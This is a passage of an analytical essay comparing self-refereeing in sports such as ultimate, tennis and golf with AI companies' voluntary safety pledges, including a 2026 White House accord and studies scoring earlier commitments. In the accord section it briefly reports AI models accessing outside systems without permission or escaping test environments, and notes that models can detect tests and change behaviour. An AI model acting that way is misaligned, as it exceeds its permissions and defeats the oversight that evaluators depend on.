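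The size of a community also affects which punishments work. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, consider a group that learns whether somebody broke the rule but not who. If nobody makes mistakes, the threat of collective punishment can keep even a very large group honest. But if each member breaks the rule by accident 5% of the time, one member's decision to cheat affects whether the group is punished only when everybody else has kept the rule. That happens 81% of the time in a group of five and 8% of the time in a group of fifty, so a member of the larger group will probably be punished whether she cheats or not.

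Large groups therefore need to identify violators and punish them individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is a federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. It monitors their sales, and producers who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. The government's approval makes these penalties easier to impose than any available to a group of basketball players.

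Some people may cheat whatever the penalty. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, found that cooperation can be impossible in a large group whose members meet at random and anonymously if a few such people might be present. Splitting into smaller groups can help, but members then miss some of the benefits of dealing with everyone else.

### Harm to people outside the group

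The inequality leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose a player gains 1 from a violation, her expected loss from it is 0.9, and a bystander loses 100. If she cares only about her own results, she will cheat whether the bystander loses 100 or nothing. A player's conscience may stop her, but the other players have no reason of their own to punish a violation that doesn't hurt them.

The rule itself can also be harmful. Green and Porter call a cartel "self-policing" when keeping the agreement is in each member's interest. In their model, each firm keeps its promise to the others, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

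Ellickson found a similar problem in whaling. The whalers' rules helped them divide the catch but did nothing to stop them from killing too many whales. Limiting the catch would have required scientific knowledge and worldwide monitoring that they didn't have. The New England whalers may not have wanted a limit, since competitors from elsewhere might have taken the whales they left. Ellickson concludes that a group's rules can harm outsiders more than they help the group's members.

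Ostrom deliberately left out cases in which users could do major harm to others or form a cartel that controlled prices. Her successful communities are therefore weak evidence about groups whose mistakes mainly hurt outsiders, as an AI developer's might. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, which summarises her work, says that insiders are better than outsiders at monitoring and enforcement. Insiders often know more about what is happening, but this helps outsiders only if insiders have a reason to act on what they know. Outsiders can give them a reason, for instance by finding violations themselves or by making violators pay for the harm.

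## How well do players police themselves, and what changes when more is at stake?

Most research on conduct in self-officiated sport relies on players' opinions of themselves or their opponents. Those opinions are encouraging, but players can be wrong about whether a call was right, and none of the studies below checked their calls against video.

### What players admit

For *Psychological Predictors of Cheating in Ultimate Frisbee* (2022), Fozzard anonymously surveyed 828 adult players through Facebook and Reddit. Most had played at club or national level. She asked whether they were likely to "misuse Spirit", which could mean contesting a call for no good reason. Fifty players (6%) said they were likely to do so in an important match or in a fun tournament.

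| "I am likely to misuse Spirit" | Important match or point | Fun tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 437 | 597 |
| Disagree | 317 | 190 |
| Neither | 41 | 23 |
| Agree | 32 | 18 |
| Strongly agree | 1 | 0 |

Players gave significantly higher answers for the important match, and Fozzard concludes that importance makes cheating more likely. But most of the difference comes from players who moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", which is still a no. The number who said yes rose only from 18 to 33.

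The players who expected to cheat in a fun tournament and those who expected to cheat in an important match were almost entirely different people. The two questions drew 51 yes answers from 50 players, so only one player said yes to both. The other 17 who expected to cheat in a fun tournament did not expect to in an important match, the opposite of the usual worry that higher stakes lead to more cheating. Perhaps they had joking or casual rule-breaking in mind. About one respondent in six did not agree that misusing Spirit counts as cheating.

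Fozzard asked only the 50 about their past conduct. Of these, 43 had misused Spirit at least once, nearly all of them "sometimes", and 36 of the 43 had felt guilty about it at least some of the time. Her survey can't show how many players have ever cheated, because she didn't ask players who thought they were unlikely to cheat in future, including any who had cheated once, regretted it and resolved to stop.

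She also looked at what kind of player is likely to cheat. Players who scored a point higher on a five-point scale of Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, had about 2.5 times the odds of saying they were likely to cheat. Players with more respect for rules had lower odds. A team couldn't use her statistical model to pick out cheats, because it sorted 94% of players correctly and guessing that nobody would cheat would have been right about as often.

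Most of the players trusted one another. About 86% thought players generally use Spirit fairly, and 52% disagreed that ultimate would benefit from referees, while 25% agreed. Players who thought they were more likely to cheat in an important match also tended to favor referees more, though the correlation was modest (0.28). They may have known how easy it was to cheat, or believed others were already doing it.

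Players make false calls, but they also let real breaches go. In the same survey, 30% said they were unlikely to make or contest a call because they didn't want to disrupt the game, and 23% because they disliked confrontation. Only 5.5% worried about getting a bad spirit score. Fozzard cites earlier research by Robbins, who found that players overlooked minor breaches to keep a game flowing. That is often sensible, but it means a game with few calls may contain many breaches.

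Xiong (2025), in *Ultimate Frisbee*, surveyed 56 players in New Zealand and interviewed two players and two leaders of ultimate organisations to find out whether the sport improves the people who play it. The players' ratings of their own conduct improved significantly from "before" to "after", especially for knowing the rules, keeping their temper and avoiding fouls. Players also said they behaved more fairly in other sports and in daily life. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the effect of ultimate from that of growing older. People who disliked the sport's ideals may also have quit before the survey.

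### What opponents' ratings can show

Spirit scores avoid one weakness of these surveys, because teams rate their opponents. The largest set comes from five international competitions in 2022, with 2,832 games and 7,025 players. *Assessing ethical behavior and self-control in elite ultimate championships* reports an average score of 10.8 out of 20, where 10 means normal, good spirit, and concludes that self-refereeing is possible at the elite level.

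The scores support that conclusion only weakly. Players rated their opponents against what they would expect in a regular game, so the average should be near 10 however people behave. If conduct got worse everywhere and players became used to it, the average could stay the same. A team that didn't notice it was cheated might also give its opponents an excellent score.

Comparing tournaments should be more informative, because they all used the same scale. The World Games, a small and highly selective event, had the lowest average, at 10.28. But the under-17 championship averaged 10.31 and the world club championships 10.47, so there is little sign that spirit falls as the level of play rises. Scores differed more by age. Players over 30 averaged 11.31 at their own world championships, and one of the oldest divisions reached 12.44. The paper suggests that self-control may improve with age.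 Older players may also care less about losing.

Scores were also lower in women's divisions than in open divisions, where most players are men. The researchers wonder whether people judge assertive women more harshly than men who behave the same way. If so, the women who give the scores in women's divisions share that prejudice, and scores from different divisions don't measure the same thing.

Amoroso, Coelho and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refereeing System in Ultimate during the Joint Junior Ultimate Championship*, looked more closely at the youth events among those five competitions, which involved 434 games and 49 national teams. They found that scores for different aspects of spirit mostly did not correlate with one another. This is mildly reassuring, because the scores for rule knowledge, fouls and communication should have risen and fallen together if teams had only been recording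 whether they liked their opponents.

There is even less evidence on golf and amateur tennis. Davies (2012) points out in *The Philosophy of Officiating*, an undergraduate thesis by an ultimate player, that nobody knows how many golfers hide their own breaches, because those who do don't report them.

### Honest players who see what they want to see

A player may make a wrong call because she is lying, or because she wants to win and sincerely sees the play in her own favour. The second problem, which we can call honest partiality, was more common than lying in top-level ultimate in the 1980s, according to the essay in Contexts.

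Its author was an observer at a match between Boston and New York at the 1991 world club championships in Toronto. A New York player dived for a poor pass and announced that he had caught it. The observer saw the disc bounce off the ground into the player's hand. He had known the player for years, thought him a good man, and believed his claim was sincere. The crowd booed, but under the rules at the time, observers couldn't comment unless the players asked them to.

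Boston's players never asked the observer for a ruling, and after a few minutes of discussion they let the catch stand. The author thinks they preferred accepting a bad call to giving up the right to officiate their own game. Their commitment to the sport's ideals kept the match friendly, but it also left in place a mistake the observer could have corrected in seconds.

Tennis offers better evidence on honest mistakes, because a ball lands either in or out. Sports Illustrated's *Oh say who can see best where a tennis ball bounces* (1982) describes how the coach Vic Braden and the biomechanist Gideon Ariel tried to find out who sees the bounce best. Players had long argued that they were closest to the ball and could feel where a shot would land.

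In the tests, line judges were more accurate than players. According to *New technology shows that linesmen, not players, are usually right*, judges watching from fixed positions made 204 filmed calls, misjudged the landing point by less than two inches on average, and got only one call clearly wrong. Braden thought running caused much of the players' error, because the jolt of each footstep briefly ruins a person's vision. If so, a player chasing a wide ball sees it worst when she has to call it.

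Later research found a limit in how the brain processes what a person sees. In *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008), the vision researcher Mather compared professional line calls with precise measurements of the bounce. He told the University of Sussex (2008) that players and line judges can place the bounce of a very fast ball to within a few centimetres, but some errors are inevitable. When a ball lands within that distance of the line, two honest people can disagree and neither can know who is right.

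Such errors may also lean in one direction. Discover's *Fooled by an Illusion, Tennis Refs Make Wrong "Out" Calls* describes a review of 4,457 randomly chosen points from Wimbledon in 2007. Officials made 83 wrong calls, 70 of which called a good ball out. David Whitney, who led the work, blames an illusion. UC Davis' *In or Out?* explains that perception runs slightly behind events, and the brain seems to compensate by placing a moving ball further along its path than it is. Mather looked for a constant error of this kind in his own line-call data and found none, so the size of the illusion in real matches is uncertain.

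If Whitney is right, perceptual error and self-interest both bias a tennis player who calls her own lines toward seeing a good ball as out. The USTA rule counters both by requiring her to resolve any doubt in her opponent's favor. It works without anyone judging her honesty, which may be why tennis has been able to rely on it among strangers.

Higher stakes can also produce more disputes without making anybody less honest. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 2,000 challenges, in which professionals asked for an electronic review of an umpire's call. Players challenged more often when more depended on the point. A player who is 30% sure that a call was wrong might let it go early in a match but challenge it on match point. Similarly, more contested fouls in a championship final don't prove more cheating.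 Unlike Ultimate players, who can contest as often as they like, the tennis players had to choose carefully because a failed challenge could cost them the chance to make another.

Outside officials with no stake in the result can still be unfair, though usually not in a way that systematically favours themselves. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2007) found that referees in the top American basketball league called more fouls on players when the refereeing crew was of a different race, and that the effect was large enough to influence who won.

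The difference between lying and partiality affects which remedy will work. The threat of exclusion can deter a player who is weighing whether to lie, but it does little to one who thinks she is telling the truth, because she doesn't believe there is anything to discover. She needs someone else to check her calls, or a rule that settles doubtful cases against her. AI companies could easily have the same problem. Suppose a test of a new model gives an ambiguous result a week before the planned release, and the people who built the model have to decide whether the result indicates danger. They could be sincere and still lean towards the answer that lets them go ahead.

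### How ultimate acquired its observers

According to the history that Rauch compiled, the students who invented ultimate expected to use referees if the game became popular, and went without them because nobody was available late at night in a school parking lot. The first college game had a referee, and so did a New Jersey high-school championship in 1974. Irv Kalb, who refereed that championship, later said of the sport without referees, "This was not the original intention." The Contexts essay, however, says that players officiated all their own games for ultimate's first 20 years, until observers arrived in the mid-1980s.

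Kalb also explained that the early games needed so little enforcement because the players were old friends who took mutual respect for granted. As the sport spread, people formed teams after reading the rules or hearing about the game secondhand, and they learned the rules without the attitude behind them. In 1978 the rule-makers wrote the spirit of the game into the preface to the rules, and observers worked at a national final that same year.

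Observers returned in 1980, and again in 1983 after a national championship game for a place in the semifinals turned violent. Players from a Dallas team had directed a racist slur at a Black opponent on a New York team, and people threw punches. A player writing in the sport's newsletter blamed people who were "too intense" because so much depended on the game.

In 1986 the captains let the head observers issue yellow and red cards in the last rounds of the national championships. The observers sent nobody off, but one argument held up the final for 25 minutes. Three years later, observers at the men's final did not have to wait for players to ask before ruling on whether the disc had touched the ground. They had little training and mostly stayed passive. Chris Van Holmes, a player and official, later called the final "a failed experiment" that left elite players distrustful of observers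 for years.

The 1991 women's national final had the opposite problem. On the point that would decide the title, a receiver and her defender tripped over each other's feet as a long pass sailed past them. The receiver called a foul and took it to the observers. That tournament's rules allowed them to answer only "foul" or "no foul", so they couldn't send the disc back to the thrower, as usually happens when players disagree. They decided that the contact was accidental but still a foul, and gave the receiver the disc on the goal line. Her team scored almost at once. Even the thrower said she had been ready to throw the pass again.

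After these two finals, most club players turned against active observers. In 1997 two people from college ultimate, Charles Kerr, a coach, and Will Deaver, a captain, revived the idea by writing new rules for a tournament in Georgia. Deaver had recently watched a world final in which the teams argued over call after call. Under the new rules, players still called all the fouls, but observers limited how long players could argue and ruled on contested calls.

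Kerr and Deaver's first version gave the disc to the defence if a foul dispute went unresolved. A rules committee noticed that this would reward defenders for contesting genuine fouls, and changed it to let the players or the observer choose to replay the pass. Forty of the 50 leading men's college teams voted to use the revised rules at the 1999 national championships. Even a player whom the association had suspended for spitting on an opponent became a regular observer at national championships.

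These observers succeeded where earlier ones had failed, perhaps partly because they worked with college players, who were more open to change than the club players who had turned against observers. Organisers had also improved the design by giving observers guidebooks and the option of a replay when nobody could be sure. Kerr said in 2004 that sportsmanship in the college game had been "phenomenal" over the previous five years, but he had helped to invent the system and was not a neutral judge. Fozzard, however, cites a finding by Robbins that adding game advisers, who help players with decisions, reduced rule violations and the number of calls.

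Other organisers wanted referees to make the calls. A league that hoped to attract money tried using six referees at a 1997 tournament, but it never spread nationally. The semi-professional American Ultimate Disc League later adopted full refereeing. In The Walrus' *The Sport with No Referees*, Nick Menzies, a Canadian national-team player, says players in refereed games know they can get away with things behind the play, because only four referees are watching instead of 14 players. If he is right, referees can make cheating more common by taking over a job that players did better.

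### How other sports took calls away from the players

Association football went through a similar stage in the 1880s. Each team in an English match supplied an umpire to hear the players' appeals, and a referee off the pitch ruled when the two umpires disagreed. In 1891, when clubs were already paying their players and competing in a national league, the rule-makers moved the referee onto the pitch and made the umpires linesmen. The original referee had much the same job as an observer in ultimate, so this kind of arrangement can turn into full refereeing, as some opponents of observers feared. In ultimate that has not happened in the quarter-century since the 1999 vote, except in leagues that set out to be commercial.

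In sailing, a match race is between two boats, and umpires follow them in motorboats and rule on fouls immediately. A foul may decide the race right away, and a later hearing would leave everyone unsure who had won, so match racing needed faster decisions whether or not the sailors were honest. Fleet racing can more easily wait for a hearing.

Men's college tennis in the top American division abolished one call that was hard to verify. Players ordinarily replay a serve that clips the net and lands in. A receiver beaten by a fast serve could therefore claim to have heard it touch the net, and the server would have trouble proving otherwise. In these college matches, play now continues after such a serve, so a false claim gains nothing. This costs less than hiring an official, but it works only for calls a sport can do without, and tennis still needs someone to judge whether a ball was out.

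At the Winter Olympics in February 2026, Sweden's men's curling team accused a Canadian opponent of touching a stone again after letting it go, which he angrily denied. World Curling then assigned officials to watch for such touches, and they removed stones in other matches. Within days, it had officials watch for them only when a team asked. Curlers had relied on one another to admit fouls, but this one takes a fraction of a second and the player may not feel it, so even a sincere denial doesn't prove that no touch occurred. The new arrangement is close to the one in ultimate, where the official waits for the players to ask.

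### Does an extra official make players behave better?

How well players police themselves is hard to judge from the number of fouls called. An extra official may raise the count by catching fouls that others would have missed, or lower it by discouraging players from committing them. A steady count could mean that the official had no effect or that the two effects cancelled out.

The best-known evidence that officials deter fouls came from a 1984 study of college basketball, which reported 34% fewer fouls after a third official joined the usual two. *Crime on the Court* (Hutchinson and Yates, 2007) found a coding error in the study. McCormick and Tollison, who wrote the 1984 study, published corrected results in *Crime on the Court, Another Look* (2007). The corrected results still indicate some deterrence, according to *Criminals on the Field* (Janhuba and Čechová, 2017), but the 34% figure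 is no longer reliable.

Ice hockey provided a cleaner test when the National Hockey League varied the number of referees from game to game. Levitt (2002), in *Testing the Economic Model of Crime*, found little sign that players committed fewer fouls with a second referee, apparently because the second referee hardly changed the chance of punishment. Heckelman and Yates (2003), in *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*, studied the following season and found that two referees enforced the rules more but did not significantly deter players. Players may commit many fouls too impulsively to weigh the risk of punishment.

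Janhuba and Čechová studied college American football, which went from seven officials to eight. The extra official led to more penalties, mainly for fouls by the attacking team in the area he was watching. But they found signs that players committed fewer of the offences that carry severe punishments. They also found limited evidence that fairly strong teams, but not others, adapted to the change. Together with the hockey results, this suggests that an official deters players when they have time to think, the official makes detection noticeably more likely, and the punishment is severe.

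All these sports already had referees, so the studies don't show what happens when players who have always called their own fouls get a referee for the first time. Menzies's complaint is about that change. A second hockey referee is one more person watching for fouls, but the 14 players in an ultimate game may stop watching for them once they have a referee.

### Where players still make the calls at the highest level

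The world championships of ultimate are the strongest evidence that self-officiating is possible when the stakes are high. Players train for years to represent their countries there, and they call their own fouls. Fozzard notes that some of these events have advisers to help with decisions, but the players keep the final say. The 2,832 games from 2022 include every level from under-17 teams to the World Games, and all of them reached a result without a referee.

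Self-officiating can fail badly at this level. The Walrus describes a semifinal between Japan and Canada at the 2013 under-23 world championships, tied at 11–11 with the next point deciding the game. Japan's captain threw the disc out of bounds and called a foul, saying a Canadian had bumped her during the throw. The Canadian admitted the contact but said it came after the release. The two shared no language, and at one point the Canadian lay down to re-enact the play. A teammate who spoke Japanese remembers Japan's coach shouting at the captain to say it was a foul, and the captain hesitating before doing so.

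The argument and a formal time-out delayed the game by about 15 minutes. Japan kept the disc and, after another dispute, won. The article's author later watched the video and thought it clearly showed no foul, but she was coaching another Canadian team at the tournament, so she may have been partial too. If the teammate's memory is right, the captain had an honest doubt at first and her own side's coach talked her out of it, even though the rules call for players to correct their own side's bad calls.

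The author still says that the system works almost all of the time and that such disputes are rare. Her account is reasonably consistent with the spirit scores. Self-officiating at world level seems to produce many ordinary games and an occasional disaster, which would barely change an average score out of 20.

Professional golf is the other major counterexample, with far more money involved. In 2010 Brian Davis was in a play-off for his first title on the PGA Tour, the main American circuit. He thought his club might have brushed a loose reed during his backswing, which the rules then forbade in that part of the course. He told an official, video confirmed the contact, and the two-stroke penalty ended his chance of winning.

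Davis reported the touch before anybody accused him, and it was so slight that it might well have gone unnoticed. But he was playing in front of cameras, with an official close by, in a sport where a reputation for cheating can follow a player for life. Professional golf therefore shows that people will penalise themselves when a great deal is at stake and others have a good chance of finding out, but not whether they would do so for the same prize if nobody were watching.

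### Which conditions mattered most

No experiment has changed one of the five conditions while holding the others fixed, so any ranking of them involves judgement. The cases are still evidence against some common assumptions.

Money mattered less than one might expect. Ultimate had its worst years when its champions won only a trophy, because pride was enough to make players fight, while professional golfers report their own breaches with large prizes at stake. High stakes did strain self-officiating, mainly by making players more partial and giving them more reason to dispute close calls. Whether self-officiating survived depended on what was available to settle those disputes.

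Repeated play also helped less than the theory of repeated games suggests. The New York team that dominated men's ultimate from 1989 met the same rivals year after year, and everybody knew its reputation. Bob Pallares, who played against it in the 1989 final, recalled that players on both sides felt justified because they thought the other team were cheats. One New York player admitted that when an opponent did something unsporting, he did something worse in return. Retaliation keeps people honest if they agree about who broke the rule. Here each side thought it was the one retaliating, so every new meeting gave them more to retaliate for.

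The small world of elite ultimate didn't shun New York either. The team kept winning, and rivals copied its tactics and, by some accounts, its attitude. It is harder for a community to exclude its best team than a mediocre cheat, because losing the best team would also spoil the championship. Troy Frever, who worked on the 1999 rules, thought that players who behave badly do get shunned and stop playing in the long run, but that observers made the system work in the short run.

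Shared culture is a more plausible explanation for fair play. Most players in Fozzard's survey thought that others played fairly, and a player who believes this has less reason to cheat in self-defence. Kalb's account of the early years suggests that friends needed hardly any enforcement, and that trouble grew as newcomers learned the rules without the attitude behind them. Culture did much less to prevent honest bias, because a player who sincerely thinks she caught the disc is already following its ideals. At Toronto in 1991, it even kept Boston from asking the one person who could have corrected the mistake.

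Visible conduct seems to matter most, but this requires more than having other people nearby. The players in the 1989 final could all see one another and still disagreed. Self-officiating held up best when players could establish what had happened in a way both sides accepted, or had a fallback that didn't require them to. Golf's cameras provided an accepted way to establish the facts, and tennis's rule on doubtful balls provides a fallback. Ultimate's observers became acceptable once they could do either, by ruling on a contested call or sending the disc back.

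## What rules have AI developers set themselves, and have they kept them?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made several sets of safety promises, some jointly with governments and others on their own. The White House accord is too recent for anyone to judge whether its signatories have kept it. Researchers have scored how well companies kept some of the earlier promises, and the results are mixed.

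### What the White House accord asks for

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

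1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
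4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the line about breaking into computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during tests and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

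All four layers concern checking, and none sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. An auditor could therefore find that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is too lax.

The accord creates no new legal duties, and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. An ultimate player is also morally bound by her sport's rules, but her opponent can stop play when she breaks one. The accord gives signatories no comparable right over one another. Trump did say the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but that differs from checking whether a company such as Google has hired an auditor.

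### What has happened since

Within a week Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

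The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

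The accord itself set no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published those that the six companies had agreed with the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

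These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 is a yes-or-no question. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined a single model. Each company will also write its own minimum standards, and the commitments remain voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

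### The case for the accord and the case against

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He calls it "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more enthusiastic, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

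Voluntary rules have practical advantages. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that they let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. Companies can also follow the same voluntary rules in countries with different laws. These advantages matter when nobody yet knows which safety measures work best.

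Trump also argued that frontier models are so complex that they are hard for an outsider to get into. That is a reason to involve the developers, who know their models best. But the complexity also makes their promises harder to check, and the argument is difficult to reconcile with an accord under which each company is to bring in an outside auditor.

Alex Pascal, who argued that the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions, thinks voluntary rules can't solve the problem. Duball quotes him as saying that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. If he is right about the race, even a company that wants to keep the accord will be under pressure to skimp on safety whenever a competitor is about to release a better model.

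*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, by Rost (2026), compares six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the promises of frontier developers. He thinks the developers' promises have the weakest design of the six. One of his tests is accountability, as defined by the political scientist Mark Bovens. An organisation is accountable if somebody can see what it does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification isn't good enough.

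The accord partly passes this test inside each company, because the board committee will see the auditors' reports and can demand changes. It does little for anyone outside the company, because the four layers don't include publishing the reports, and neither the public nor the other signatories can penalise a company that ignores them.

Even some signatories treat the accord as incomplete. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, finds this reference vague, though it leaves room for a tougher federal system later.

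### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more sets of promises followed within ten weeks. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced a declaration on frontier AI, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories commit to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods.

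Ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the companies promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down, but did not agree on shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

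In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had brought AI leaders together two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles. The signatories commit to building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keeping humans in control, and protecting the environment. LaCasse notes that it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone. They are also so general that two fair-minded people could look at the same model and disagree about whether its developer had kept them.

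### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from an earlier White House agreement. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All of the accord's six signatories except xAI were among these 16 companies.

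The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. The last two commitments were to research AI's risks to society and to support its use on problems such as climate change and cancer.

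Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording as far as possible. For example, the commitment on model weights became three questions, including whether the company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

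The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia, both of which later signed the 2026 accord.

The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, which could mean that belonging to a small group encourages companies to keep their word. But they were also large developers of the kind of model the commitments were meant to cover, and most of them had signed first. Some of the other signatories developed few models of their own, so a promise to guard unreleased weights hardly applied to them. The study can't separate these explanations.

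The scores also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models and rewarded people for finding flaws even if it had made no promises at the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that soon after making a promise, companies report what they have done to fulfil it and which of those steps they would have taken anyway.

### Why silence and a broken promise look alike

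The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about how, because the details would help thieves, would score zero, the same as a company that protects its weights poorly and publishes nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

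The scores can also be too generous. The researchers relied on what companies said about themselves and left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They did this partly for fairness, since it let each company control its own score. But a company could describe an excellent testing programme, neglect it, and still score full marks.

So the study mostly measures how much evidence of compliance companies have published. That evidence matters because a promise is credible only if outsiders have some reason to believe it. In the theory of repeated games, people can't deter cheating if they can't tell cheats from honest players. The public can barely tell which companies secure their model weights well, so a company gets little credit for spending heavily on security and can save the money without anyone noticing.

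Publishing more would help with some promises more than with others. A company can easily prove that it pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Proving that a model is safe is harder, partly because, as Rost points out, recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour.

### What companies' own safety frameworks promise

AI companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and twelve of them have published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted some criteria more heavily than others.

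Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers and a way to look for unknown ones | 16% | 47% |
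| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and measurable warning signs | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

The low scores are partly excusable, because aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry will naturally fall short of it. The gap between the median score and the score a company would get by combining the best practices is harder to excuse, because at least one competitor has already adopted each of those practices. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow methods from other industries without solving any new technical problem.

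Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention a senior executive responsible for risk. The White House accord addresses part of this weakness by calling for an internal team, an auditor and a board committee. It does less to make companies define how much risk they would accept, on which none scored as much as 25%. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them.

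Unlike the scores for the 2023 commitments, these scores measure what companies promised in writing, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ. A developer might be very careful despite having a vague framework, or might ignore a detailed one. The scores also depend on judgement, though the researchers published their reasons for all 780 so that others could check them.

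### Late and missing safety reports

It is easier to tell whether a company has published a document on time, and several have not. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 but published its safety report weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took about six.

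xAI clearly missed its deadline, because it had named one. The other two cases are open to argument. Google said that its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies were relying on their own classification of a model to explain why they hadn't yet published a report, or didn't need to.

The wording of the 2023 commitments leaves room for such arguments. The first version covered only models more powerful than any in the industry at the time, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could release one model after another without the commitments applying to any of them. The September 2023 version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

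### How these rules compare with a sport's rule book

Unlike golfers, AI developers write their own rules, and one developer, Zuckerberg, apparently wrote much of the White House accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that he then drafted it.

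People can write good rules for themselves, as the inventors of ultimate and the communities Ostrom studied did. But Ostrom's farmers went without water if their rules failed, whereas many of the people a dangerous AI model might harm had no part in writing the accord.

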